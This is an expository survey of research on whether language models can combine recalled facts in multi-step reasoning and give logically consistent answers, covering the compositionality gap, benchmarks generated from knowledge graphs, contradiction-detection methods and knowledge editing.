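Reasoning in writing removes most of the difficulty of combining recalled facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of multi-step questions correctly when it could reason first. When it had to answer immediately, it did worse than Claude Opus 4, which answered 31% of the two-step questions correctly.

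A question can be hard for a model even when the prompt contains the facts needed to answer it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's years of birth, said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for one person's year of birth. Guessing among the three years is right a third of the time. Only the largest transformers, the standard type of language model, did better than guessing. They were right about 50% of the time, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

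Large models have trouble too when there is more than one path to follow. Detkov and colleagues gave models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of links. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a neighbour of a given point at least 99% of the time, but could name a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. The second task takes more than following a chain, because a point has several neighbours and the answer can't be one of them.

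### Why recall in a single pass is hard

A model that writes out its reasoning can first write "Spielberg". The name is then part of its input, so it has only a single-step question left to answer. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model of recall. In that model, answering directly takes more capacity as steps are added, but writing out the intermediate steps reduces the capacity needed to that of a single step.

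A model that doesn't write out its reasoning has to find the bridge entity and use it in one pass through its layers, the successive stages of computation between the input and the next word. *MicroLens* (2026) traces this process in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, as it completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A tool that translates internal states into words showed "Texas" at the position of "Dallas". Replacing that "Texas" with "California" changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, so the model was using the bridge entity. Making the same replacement in a later layer, at the end of the sentence, led the model to name a state instead of a capital, perhaps because too few layers remained to find the capital.

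This suggests that the second fact has to be available in the layers after the one where the bridge entity appears. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model on invented facts to see when that happens. The model learned every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-step training examples. It learned to answer new two-step questions if their second fact had appeared in these examples, and eventually did so even if the first fact had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training lasted.

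Zhang and colleagues explain this by what the upper layers learn. When the model learns a single fact, such as Spielberg's year of birth, the lower layers already produce "1946", and the upper layers only have to turn it into output. In the question about *Jaws*, the lower layers produce "Spielberg" instead, and the upper layers have never learned to get from "Spielberg" to "1946". In support of this explanation, training the upper layers directly on the missing facts greatly improved accuracy, as did a looped design that sends the internal states through the same layers a second time.

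Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Their small models answered 97% of single-step questions but only about 1% of two-step ones, such as when someone's closest friend was born. When the researchers added combined facts about some of the people to the training text, accuracy on those people rose to as much as 76% but stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way to combine facts.

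The results varied widely with the form of the added text. Text that named the friend gave 2% when used alone, while text that omitted the friend's name gave 54% as ordinary sentences and 71% as triples.

In this experiment, people without combined facts had friends who also had none. Both steps were therefore new, so the experiment can't show which one caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues varied the steps separately, and their results suggest that the second step caused it.

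### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models with two-step questions about celebrities and other encyclopaedic facts. They introduced the term "compositionality gap" for the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong, among those for which it gets both single steps right. If a model gets both steps right for 60 questions but answers only 45 of those two-step questions correctly, its gap is 15/60, or 25%. They found that the gap persisted in models up to the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

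The gap resembles a violation rate, except that the premises have to be correct, not just accepted by the model. It also counts refusals, so a model that replies "I don't know" to the question about *Jaws* has a wider gap even though it has not contradicted itself.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models:

| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
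| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, with reasoning | 18% |

The gap shrank as models got larger, but the 405-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 70-billion-parameter version. The remaining gap in the two reasoning models is surprising, given how much written reasoning helped in Greenblatt's test. The prompts may partly explain it. In the main experiment they used ten pairs of inputs and outputs instead of a question in words, so a model had to work out from the examples which two steps to take. Only two of the four tasks behind these figures involve facts about the world. The other two are adding 100 to a number and doubling it, and giving the Spanish word for a word's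 opposite.

### Right answers without the bridge entity

A model can also answer a two-step question correctly without combining the two facts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses 20 chains, including one from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so a model that names the city it most associates with the tower will be right without using the link through France. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's chains runs from the Toyota Alphard, a car, to the company Toyota to its headquarters in the city of Toyota, so a model can copy the answer from the question.

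Other shortcuts are harder to spot. The training text may state the combined fact outright, or one answer may be so common that a guess is often right. A large test needs a way to exclude all these shortcuts.

Detkov and colleagues removed every chain in which Wikidata directly links two entities that aren't neighbours in the chain. They also removed every chain in which an entity's name appears in the name of an earlier entity, which would exclude the Toyota chain. The first filter catches only links that Wikidata records, so some of the combined facts may still be in a model's training data.

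*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that no earlier text could contain the combined answer. Without writing out their reasoning, the models could combine an invented fact with a real one, but not two invented facts. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest this is because a real fact may have served as the second step of some combination during ordinary training, while a newly taught fact never has.

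Researchers can also look for the bridge entity inside the model. Khandelwal and Pavlick did this in a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using questions that the model answered correctly. When it translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the opposite appeared in its internal states before the translation did. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director in those states. They conclude that the model sometimes computes the answer directly from the first entity.

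Failing to find the director is weaker evidence than finding the opposite, because the method can miss an entity that is there. In the Dallas example, *MicroLens* found "Texas" from layer 7 with one tool, but only from layer 22 with the kind of tool that Khandelwal and Pavlick mainly used. Khandelwal and Pavlick did get similar results with a second method. A model that reaches the right answer directly is still consistent, but the route matters when a tester wants to know whether the model will also be consistent about facts it has never seen combined.

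### Current frontier models

Greenblatt designed his questions so that shortcuts would rarely work. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The answer is radon, element 86, and hardly any text would connect it with Tesla's age at death. Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. Missing knowledge can't explain many of Opus 4.5's failures, because it answered 99.7% of the single-step questions correctly.

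The models had to give the answer immediately. The table shows the share of questions they got right:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

At four steps, every model was at or near chance. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that followed the question with the numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more positions at which to compute before it replies. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's scores were 46% and 18%.

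Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. He estimates a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the model's scores. The model's near-chance result at four steps supports this low estimate, since hidden reasoning should have helped there too.

Later in 2026, Subramani reported a further jump in multi-hop reasoning in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*. He wrote 24 new questions and asked each at least 20 times, with reasoning turned off. Four of them ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the person a certain city's airport is named after. Each row of the table adds a step to the description of that city.

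| City | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The national capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Albert Einstein's birthplace" in place of "Ulm" | 20% | 0% |

Few airports are named after inventors, so a model might find the inventor without identifying the city. Astra probably didn't rely on this, because its accuracy fell considerably as the description of the city grew longer. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps and Sol two or three. He calls the study unsystematic, and the estimates are rough because they are based on only 24 questions by one person.

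Subramani suspects that Astra does better because it has a looped design, which would give it several chances to look up facts stored in its early layers. Looping also helped in Zhang and colleagues' small model. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence. Subramani doesn't consider that an explanation, because some specific mechanism must make the extra steps possible.

### Loops that prove a contradiction

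All of these tests need an answer key. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, detect contradictions without one by drawing a model's answers as arrows in a graph.

Suppose a model says that the first Moon landing came before the release of *Jaws*, that *Jaws* came before the fall of the Berlin Wall, and that the Wall fell before the Moon landing. "Before" is transitive, so the first two answers imply that the landing came before the fall of the Wall, which contradicts the third. If we draw an arrow from the earlier event to the later one for each answer, the arrows form a loop. We can tell from any such loop that at least one answer is wrong, without knowing the dates. If there is no loop, we can put the events in an order that fits every answer, although that order may still be wrong.

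The inconsistency score measures how far the answers are from such an order. Lin and colleagues ask about each pair in both directions, so three events produce six answers. If the model makes the same claim in both directions, each arrow in the example counts twice. In the order landing, *Jaws*, Wall, four arrows point forward and two point back. The score is the number of backward arrows divided by the number of pairs, which is N(N − 1)/2 for N events, so here it is 2/3, or 67%.

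The divisor is the number of pairs because some order always leaves at least half of the arrows pointing forward. Each pair has two answers, so a score of 10% means that about 5% of the answers would have to change. Finding the best order is impractical for large sets, so Lin and colleagues approximate it by sorting the events by how many arrows point to them. This approximation can overstate the inconsistency but not understate it.

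The score also counts contradictions that involve just two events. A model that always answered "before" would put the landing before *Jaws* and *Jaws* before the landing, and would score 100% without any failure to combine facts. A model that answered by coin flip would give contradictory answers on about half the pairs, which alone would produce a score of about 50%.

Lin and colleagues asked about the dates of 20 artworks, 20 ancient figures and 20 recent ones. For maps, they drew separate arrows for east–west and north–south. The table gives results for 9 of the 12 models, in percent:

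| Model | Artworks | Ancient figures | Recent figures | US states, east–west | US states, north–south | Family tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 13.7 |
| o1-mini | 21.9 | 36.8 | 14.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4 | 18.5 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 9.8 |
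| Qwen3-235B | 21.2 | 57.1 | 63.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 56.4 | 83.7 | 64.4 | 89.7 | 68.5 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 88.2 | 24.0 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.2 | 56.1 | 50.1 | 73.8 | 20.7 | 71.6 |

The family column measures accuracy, not consistency. The prompt gave ten relations among 11 people, which determine all the others, and the score is the share of wrong answers. Most of the mistakes involved in-laws or gender. For example, DeepSeek-R1 described the same person as one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

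Several small models did far worse on east–west than on north–south. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the negative numbers used for western longitudes. That can only be part of the reason, because a model that always swapped east and west would produce a mirror image of the map, which contains no loops and would score 0%. The models must have swapped them for some pairs but not others, or been biased towards one answer regardless of the pair.

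A test with a fictional map isolates the effect of combining facts. GPT-4o made no errors when the prompt gave the coordinates of 20 places. It got about 72% of the answers wrong when the prompt instead gave each place's position relative to the previous one, so that the model had to add up a chain of steps. The error rate on the chains was at most about 3% for o4-mini, which reasons before answering.

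### Repairing the answers

Lin and colleagues propose two repairs. The first reverses the backward arrows, which leaves a complete order without loops. The second gives each event a position x on a line and adds a penalty of max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ) for each answer that puts event i before event j. The penalty is zero if j comes at least one unit after i. A program then looks for the positions that minimize the total penalty.

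Both repair methods always produce consistent answers, but the repaired answers are true only if most of the original ones were. When Lin and colleagues reversed a few random arrows in the correct order of the US states, the second method recovered almost all of the true order. The first method produced a recognisable map of the United States from GPT-4o's answers, but a nearly random one from Qwen2-7B's.

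Neither method can identify the true order in the three-event example. Reversing any one of the three claims removes the loop, but only one of these reversals gives the true order. The penalties don't help, because the positions cancel out around a loop, so the total can't fall below 3. The correct order, with the events at 0, 1 and 2, has a total of 3, and so does putting all three events at the same point. With 20 events, each pair is part of many possible loops, so the correct answers can outweigh a few wrong ones. Both methods change only the list of answers, so the model would make the same mistakes again.

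### What a failed combination can mean

A model may fail a two-step question because it doesn't know one of the premises, because it knows both but fails to link them, or because it lacks the rule that connects them to the conclusion. These causes call for different remedies, and a tester can tell them apart by asking for the same fact in several ways:

| Test | Missing premise | Failed link | Missing rule |
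|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step questions | At least one wrong | Right | Right |
| "Who is the mother of Tom's mother?", answered at once | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| The same question with written reasoning | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "Who is Tom's maternal grandmother?", with both premises in the prompt and written reasoning | Right | Right | Wrong |

The table assumes that only one cause is present and that the model has no shortcut. The single-step questions must also go in the same direction as the two-step question, since a model may answer correctly about a fact in only one direction. A missing rule is unlikely with "grandmother" but much more plausible with "second cousin once removed".

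Wrong answers can also show which step failed. The three small models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* got nearly every single step right but completed only 11 or 12 of the 20 chains on the first wording. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge entity, for example "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Gemma-3-4B often did the same in *MicroLens*, answering "Florida" when asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa. In these cases the models had found the bridge entity, so they failed after the first step. For longer chains, *Omanic* (2026) provides 967 four-step questions with an answer for every step, so a tester can see where a model's reasoning first goes wrong.

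In Kassner and colleagues' experiment, BERT had learned the premises but had to recall them, so its failure at composition could mean either that it didn't link the premises or that it hadn't learned the rule for combining them. Zhu and colleagues' grandfather test is a better test of the rule because it gives the premises in the prompt.

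## What have large tests generated from knowledge graphs found?

A program that applies rules to a knowledge graph can generate thousands of test questions along with their correct answers. Drowzee, a system Li and colleagues published in 2024, automates every step, from collecting the facts to grading the reasons a model gives. It mainly measures whether models get derived facts right, which is not quite the same as whether their answers agree with each other. Several later tests have the same problem.

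### From a triple to a verdict

Li and colleagues collected 1,647,206 triples about 54,483 entities from Wikipedia and Wikidata. The entities come from nine domains, including geography, history, health and mathematics. Drowzee applies five kinds of rule to them:

| Rule | Stored facts | Derived fact |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Bob Dylan won the Nobel Prize | "Bob Dylan did not win the Nobel Prize" is false |
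| Symmetric | Haruki Murakami is different from Haruki Uemura | Haruki Uemura is different from Haruki Murakami |
| Inverse | Murakami was influenced by Richard Brautigan | Brautigan influenced Murakami |
| Transitive | Murakami is located in Kyoto, and Kyoto in Japan | Murakami is located in Japan |
| Composite | Two or more facts, combined by several rules | A fact that takes several steps to reach |

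The derivations run in Prolog, a programming language in which the user states facts and rules and the software finds what follows from them.

One of the questions is about Dmitry Karbyshev, a Russian general, and Louis Bernacchi, an Australian physicist. Both served in the First World War, which the graph records, in effect, as (Karbyshev, served in, World War I) and (Bernacchi, served in, World War I). A rule then links two people who served in the same war by a new relation, "served in the same war as". This is a composition whose second step runs backwards, from the war to Bernacchi. A template turns the derived triple into a question whose correct answer is yes.

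The model was prompted to answer yes, no or "I don't know", to reason step by step, and then to list the facts it used. Llama2-7B answered yes, concluding that the two men had been alive during the same wars and so might have fought in one together. But it wrote that Karbyshev was born in 1960 and had fought in the Chechen wars and in Ukraine, and that Bernacchi died in 1974. Karbyshev in fact died in 1945 and Bernacchi in 1942.

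A yes/no test would have marked this answer as correct, but Drowzee marks it as an error because it also compares the model's reasons with the stored facts. It extracts triples from the reply and builds a small graph from them, with entities as points and relations as links. It then compares this graph with the graph of the correct facts using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items the two graphs share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Drowzee calculates this once for the entities and once for the relations, and records an error if either figure is below 0.8.

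Taken literally, this formula also penalises good answers that include extra detail. Suppose the three entities in the correct graph are the two men and the war. If a model gives the right reasons and correctly adds that Bernacchi served in the Royal Naval Volunteer Reserve, it has named four entities. The overlap is then 3/4, or 0.75, which counts as an error.

Li and colleagues checked the grading by hand. Drowzee classified all 270 answers in one sample correctly. From this, they estimate that it is right 99.6% of the time, using Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the success rate after n successes in n trials as (n + 1)/(n + 2), here 271/272. However, they used the same 270 answers to choose the 0.8 threshold, so I expect Drowzee to do somewhat worse on new ones. In a separate comparison on 100 hand-checked cases, Drowzee again made no mistakes, while two graders that match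 strings of text got 82% and 85% right.

### Drowzee's results in 2024

Li and colleagues asked six models 7,200 questions. Error rates ranged from 24.7% for GPT-4 to 59.8% for the worst model, and GPT-3.5's was 42.1%. The larger versions of Llama 2 and Mistral's models made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, and the smaller versions made more. The models generally did worst on mathematics and the natural sciences, where many questions were about obscure objects such as individual asteroids. All six models are several generations old, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

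The study attributes about half of the errors to faulty inference and about 40% to false facts. However, GPT-4 sorted the errors into types, and when the researchers reviewed 100 of its decisions, they found that about 71% were right. With that many sorting mistakes, the gap of about ten percentage points could easily shrink or vanish.

Transitive rules produced the most errors in 2024, followed by composite rules. A year later, with three more models in the test, composite rules produced the most, followed by transitive rules. Neither ranking shows that one kind of rule is harder for models than another, because each rule applies to different relations and entities. A transitive question about asteroids, for example, might be hard because of its subject rather than the rule.

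Li and colleagues did not test the symmetric rule separately. They say it introduces no new knowledge on its own and use it mainly as a step in composite rules. This is reasonable for a database, where anyone who can look up "Peru borders Chile" can also see that Chile borders Peru, but not for a language model, which can recall a fact in one direction and miss it in the other.

The researchers also edited the weights of open models to add derived facts. The models answered related questions better after about 150 edits, but after more than 1,000 they tended to produce large amounts of meaningless text.

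### Accuracy, refusals and ambiguous questions

Drowzee derives the conclusion from the graph and checks the model's answer against it, without testing the premises in separate questions. Suppose a model has 1960 as Karbyshev's birth year and therefore answers that he and Bernacchi never served in the same war. Drowzee counts an error, even though the answer is consistent with that birth year. Measuring a violation rate would require the model's own answers about each man's service.

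Drowzee counts "I don't know" as correct, which makes the error rates even harder to interpret. A model that declines 40% of the questions and gets 40% of the rest wrong has an error rate of 24%, the same as a model that answers every question and gets 24% wrong. That rate is slightly lower than GPT-4's.

A later study, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of how much this matters. It used Drowzee's method to generate 10,000 questions, but told the models to choose yes or no even when unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 35% right, although Drowzee had counted 57.9% of its answers as correct. The questions were different, so we can't attribute the whole gap to refusals.

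Guessing would have scored 50%, and a model can only do that much worse if its mistakes are systematic. One possible reason is that GPT-3.5 tended to answer no, while most of the right answers were yes because the questions came from derived facts. GPT-3.5 still reported an average confidence of 94%. GPT-4o got 63% right and o1 got 73%.

Some of the remaining mistakes may be due to the questions themselves. The researchers selected 2,000 questions and checked by hand that each was unambiguous. On these, o1's accuracy was 81% and GPT-4o's was 68%, both higher than on the full set, while GPT-3.5's stayed at 35%. People recruited online got 66% right, so the questions are hard for humans too, at least without looking anything up.

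One of Drowzee's examples shows how the expected answer to a question can be wrong. The first question is whether Crohn's disease and Huntington's disease could share similar symptoms, and the expected answer is yes. The system then generates a question with the opposite meaning, whether their symptoms are totally different, and the expected answer is no. The 2025 version drops the word "totally", and the expected answer is still no. But Crohn's is a disease of the bowel and Huntington's of the brain, so a doctor asked whether they have different symptoms would surely say yes.

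### Adding time

*Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) extended Drowzee to questions about when events happened. It used metric temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this will happen within three years" or "this will remain true until that begins". Each event has a first and a last year, and Prolog computes the years in which a statement about it is true.

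For example, the original *Ben 10* television series ran from 2005 to 2008. The statement "the series will be on air at some point between one and three years from now" was therefore true from 2002 (2005 − 3) to 2007 (2008 − 1). The year 2000 is outside this range, so the right answer for it is no.

Claude 3.5 answered yes. It gave the correct dates, December 2005 to April 2008, and then wrote that they fell between 2001 and 2003. The reply is inconsistent as well as wrong, because its conclusion contradicts the dates it gave.

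Across nine models and 1,800 questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 16.7% to 39.2%. These are lower than the rates on the original questions, and Li, Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have some ability to reason about time. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions cover different facts.

Wording may also explain part of the result. The templates ask whether an event "finally" or "globally" happened within a period. In temporal logic, "finally" means at some point in the period and "globally" means throughout it, but in ordinary English "finally" suggests a long wait and "globally" means all over the world. These two operators, along with "until", produced the most errors. The prompt mentions metric temporal logic, and a language model polished the questions, so I don't know how much confusion remained.

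### When the prompt supplies the facts

A model may get a Drowzee question wrong because it never learned the facts. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this problem by putting triples from the graph into the prompt. They collect the triples within a few links of the entity being asked about, then ask the model whether a statement is correct given those triples.

The study's rules concern whole statements joined by "not", "and" and "or", so it doesn't test rules about symmetric or inverse relations. A model is consistent on "p and q" if it accepts the combination exactly when it accepts both parts. Llama2-7B broke this rule when it accepted the combined statement that artistic gymnastics is played in Brazil and was a sport at the 2012 Olympics, but rejected the statement that it is played in Brazil.

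Ghosh and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on Freebase statements with the correct labels. Averaged over all the tests, accuracy rose from 69% to 88% and consistency from 74% to 88%. Most of the gains carried over to two graphs that the models had not trained on. The table gives Llama2-7B's results on one of these, NELL, in percent:

| Statement | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
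|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact and a false version of it | 71 | 94 | 44 | 88 |
| p and q | 26 | 81 | 71 | 91 |
| p or q | 75 | 73 | 95 | 78 |

In the last row, training surprisingly made the model much less consistent. A bias towards answering yes would explain this. Suppose that all four combinations of true and false for p and q are equally common. Then "p and q" is true in a quarter of cases and "p or q" in three quarters. A model that always answered yes would be 25% accurate on "and" and 75% accurate on "or", and perfectly consistent on both. Before training, Llama2-7B's accuracy was 26% and 75%. Its 95% consistency on "or" therefore probably meant very little, and training reduced it along with the bias.

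The improvement in consistency in the first row has a simpler explanation, which is that it follows from the improvement in accuracy. A model is consistent on a pair if it gets both statements right or both wrong. If it never gets both wrong, its consistency is twice its accuracy minus 100%. Llama2-7B has an accuracy of 94% after training, so the formula gives 2 × 94 − 100 = 88%, which is the consistency the study reports. The formula comes within two percentage points of the reported consistency in all 18 cases, which cover three models on three graphs before and after training.

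Ghosh and colleagues deliberately train for accuracy, and point out that a model that is right about a fact and its negation must also be consistent about them. But the training gives no evidence that a model has learned to give consistent answers when it is wrong. On NELL statements of the form "p and (q or r)", Llama2-13B's consistency rose from 75% to 85% while its accuracy fell from 42% to 38%.

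Instructing the models to answer yes when the fact is in the context, and no otherwise, made Llama2-13B slightly worse. For the larger Llama2-70B and GPT-4o, instructions tended to improve consistency without any training.

### Why larger models can score lower

ProbCT, a set of tests that Richardson and colleagues released in September 2026, uses a model's probabilities instead of its answers. Their framework, ModelLog, takes the probability that a model gives to the next word, rescales it to estimate whether the word is an acceptable continuation, and calculates the probability that a rule holds. A model passes an item if this probability is higher than it would be for coin flips.

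The researchers generated the items from knowledge graphs and tested 12 base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. The table gives the pass rates for the smallest and largest model in each family, in percent:

| Model | Transitivity | Implication | Negation | Exclusive categories | Exclusive places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 81.0 | 79.7 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 18.5 |
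| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 40.4 | 45.2 | 19.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 52.7 | 68.7 | 23.1 | 64.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.2 | 50.0 | 22.7 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 76.4 | 82.8 | 17.2 | 58.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 56.4 | 64.1 | 20.9 | 65.9 | 12.6 |

An implication item checks, for example, whether a model that accepts "A golden retriever is a dog" also accepts "A golden retriever is a mammal". A transitivity item adds the premise that every dog is a mammal. An exclusivity item requires the model to accept exactly one of two statements, such as "Paris is in Germany" and "Paris is in France".

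In all three families, the largest model did much worse than the smallest on transitivity and implication. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. They find that larger models shift probability from the general word to the specific one. The smallest Gemma model rated the conclusion 0.17 higher than the premise on average, and the largest rated it 0.24 lower.

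That shift may just mean that the larger models predict text better. Writers call golden retrievers dogs far more often than they call them mammals. The rescaling can't correct for this because it applies the same adjustment to every word that could follow "A golden retriever is a", which leaves "dog" ahead of "mammal".

The scoring also favors models that give correct answers low probabilities. If p is the probability of the premise and q that of the conclusion, an implication fails with probability p(1 − q), and the model passes the item if this is below 25%. A small model that gives both "dog" and "mammal" a probability of 0.2 passes, since 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. A larger model that gives "dog" 0.9 and "mammal" 0.6 fails, since 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, although it gives both correct answers a much higher probability. A conditional violation rate would remove much of this advantage, because it divides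 by the cases in which a model accepts the premise.

Ignorance has the opposite effect on the exclusivity and negation items. A model passes these only if it gives one statement more than 50% and the other less, so it fails if it gives both less than 50%. The low pass rates in these columns may therefore partly reflect how the method rescales probabilities, although Richardson and colleagues got similar patterns with other rescaling methods.

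### Have leading models outgrown these tests?

The models in ProbCT are small, and most of the older results come from models that have long since been replaced. *LogiConBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast score above 95% on earlier consistency benchmarks, including *BeliefBank* and the fact-checking sets from Ghosh and colleagues. These benchmarks can therefore no longer distinguish between the best models.

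*LogiConBench* generates its tests from logical formulas rather than a knowledge graph. A program builds the formulas with "and", "or", "not" and "if", then turns them into sentences with randomly chosen words. In one task, a model sees two to five statements, each labelled true or false, and has to say whether the labels contradict each other. Without worked examples, GPT-5 got 90% right with two statements and 87.5% with five.

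Weaker models had strong biases that don't show in their averages. With five statements, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised 95.1% of the consistent sets but only 2.4% of the contradictory ones, so it must have called nearly everything consistent. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had the opposite bias with two statements, recognising 11.1% of the consistent sets and 94.6% of the contradictory ones. Both averages are close to the 50% that guessing would give.

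In a second, much harder task, the model has to list every way of labelling the statements true or false that avoids a contradiction. For example, there are eight ways to label the statements "Ann is tall and kind", "Ann is tall" and "Ann is tall or kind", and four are consistent: all true, only the first false, only the third true, and all false. An answer counts only if the list is exactly right. GPT-5 did best of the 14 models, with 34% of items correct, and most of the others got less than 1%.

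The answer key may contain errors. *LogiConBench* describes a program that finds the consistent labellings by checking linked statements two at a time, but some contradictions appear only when three statements are checked together. For example, if "Ann is tall and kind" and "Ann is tall and rich" are both true, then "Ann is tall, kind and rich" must also be true. Labelling the first two true and the third false is a contradiction, although no two of those labels conflict. A model that correctly left out this labelling could be marked wrong, so the 34% figure may understate what GPT-5 can do.

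The benchmarks on which GPT-5 scores 95% deal mainly with the logic of whole statements. They don't test whether a model treats "borders" as working in both directions and "parent of" as working in only one, so none of these results show that leading models reliably follow the rules of knowledge graphs.

### Symmetry, inversion and false reversals

The generated tests cover the rules of knowledge-graph completion unevenly:

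| Test | Symmetry | Inversion | Transitivity or composition | Reversals that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drowzee | Within composite rules | Yes | Both | No |
| Ghosh and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| ProbCT | No | No | Transitivity | No |
| *LogiConBench* | No | No | Only between whole statements | No |

Drowzee does test inversion, but only with yes/no questions, which a model may answer correctly even if it can't recall the fact in reverse.

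The last column shows the most serious gap. None of these tests has negative controls that reverse an asymmetric relation, so that the correct answer is "no". Drowzee's "no" questions use negations and opposites, which keep the two entities in the same order. The false statements in the fact-checking study replace the tail with another entity.

Generating the missing questions would be easy, since the same 1.6 million triples contain many relations that never hold in both directions. Deciding which relations those are is harder. The 2025 version of Drowzee allows its symmetric and transitive rules for relations that are noun phrases, and gives "place of birth" as one example. Someone has to choose the rule for each relation in advance, and if they wrongly chose the symmetric rule for "place of birth", the answer key would list Barack Obama as Honolulu's place of birth.

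## When one fact is changed, do the facts it implies change too?

A model may answer that Chile borders Peru because it applied symmetry, or because it read that sentence in training. Knowledge editing, which people use to correct errors or update old facts without retraining, helps to separate the two. A tester edits a trained model so that it gives a new answer to one question, then asks about the facts that follow from that answer. The test works better if the new fact is false. For example, if a model is edited to say that Marie Curie's husband was Niels Bohr, and it then names Curie as Bohr's wife, it can't have memorised that answer, because no training text describes the marriage.

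### How an edit works

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on the new fact, often with a limit on how far each weight may move. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, which makes a more targeted change. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, ROME treats a matrix W in one of the model's layers as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is W's input vector when the model processes "Marie Curie", and the value is the output, Wk. ROME searches for a new value, v, that makes the model answer "Niels Bohr", then adds a matrix to W so that k now produces v.

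The added matrix has the form (v − Wk)uᵀ, where u is a vector chosen so that u · k = 1. For any other key k′, the output changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by u · k′. A question about Bohr's wife starts from Bohr's name and so has a different key. If u · k′ is 0.05 for that key, the output changes by only 5% as much, and the change still favours the answer "Niels Bohr", not "Marie Curie". We should therefore expect ROME to fail on reversed questions, and the ROME paper says that changing both directions takes two edits.

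A third method leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt, for example after the words "Imagine that".

### One edit and its consequences

The table shows what should happen if the edit makes Bohr Curie's husband:

| Question | Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was Marie Curie's husband? | None, this is the edit | Pierre Curie | Niels Bohr |
| Who was Niels Bohr's spouse? | Symmetry of "spouse of" | Margrethe Nørlund | Marie Curie |
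| Who was Niels Bohr's wife? | Inversion of "husband" and "wife" | Margrethe Nørlund | Marie Curie |
| In which city was Marie Curie's husband born? | Composition | Paris | Copenhagen |

A tester also needs questions whose answers should not change, such as where Curie was born, which is still Warsaw. "Who was Niels Bohr's husband?" is a useful negative control, because a model that answers "Marie Curie" has linked the two names without learning which of them is the husband.

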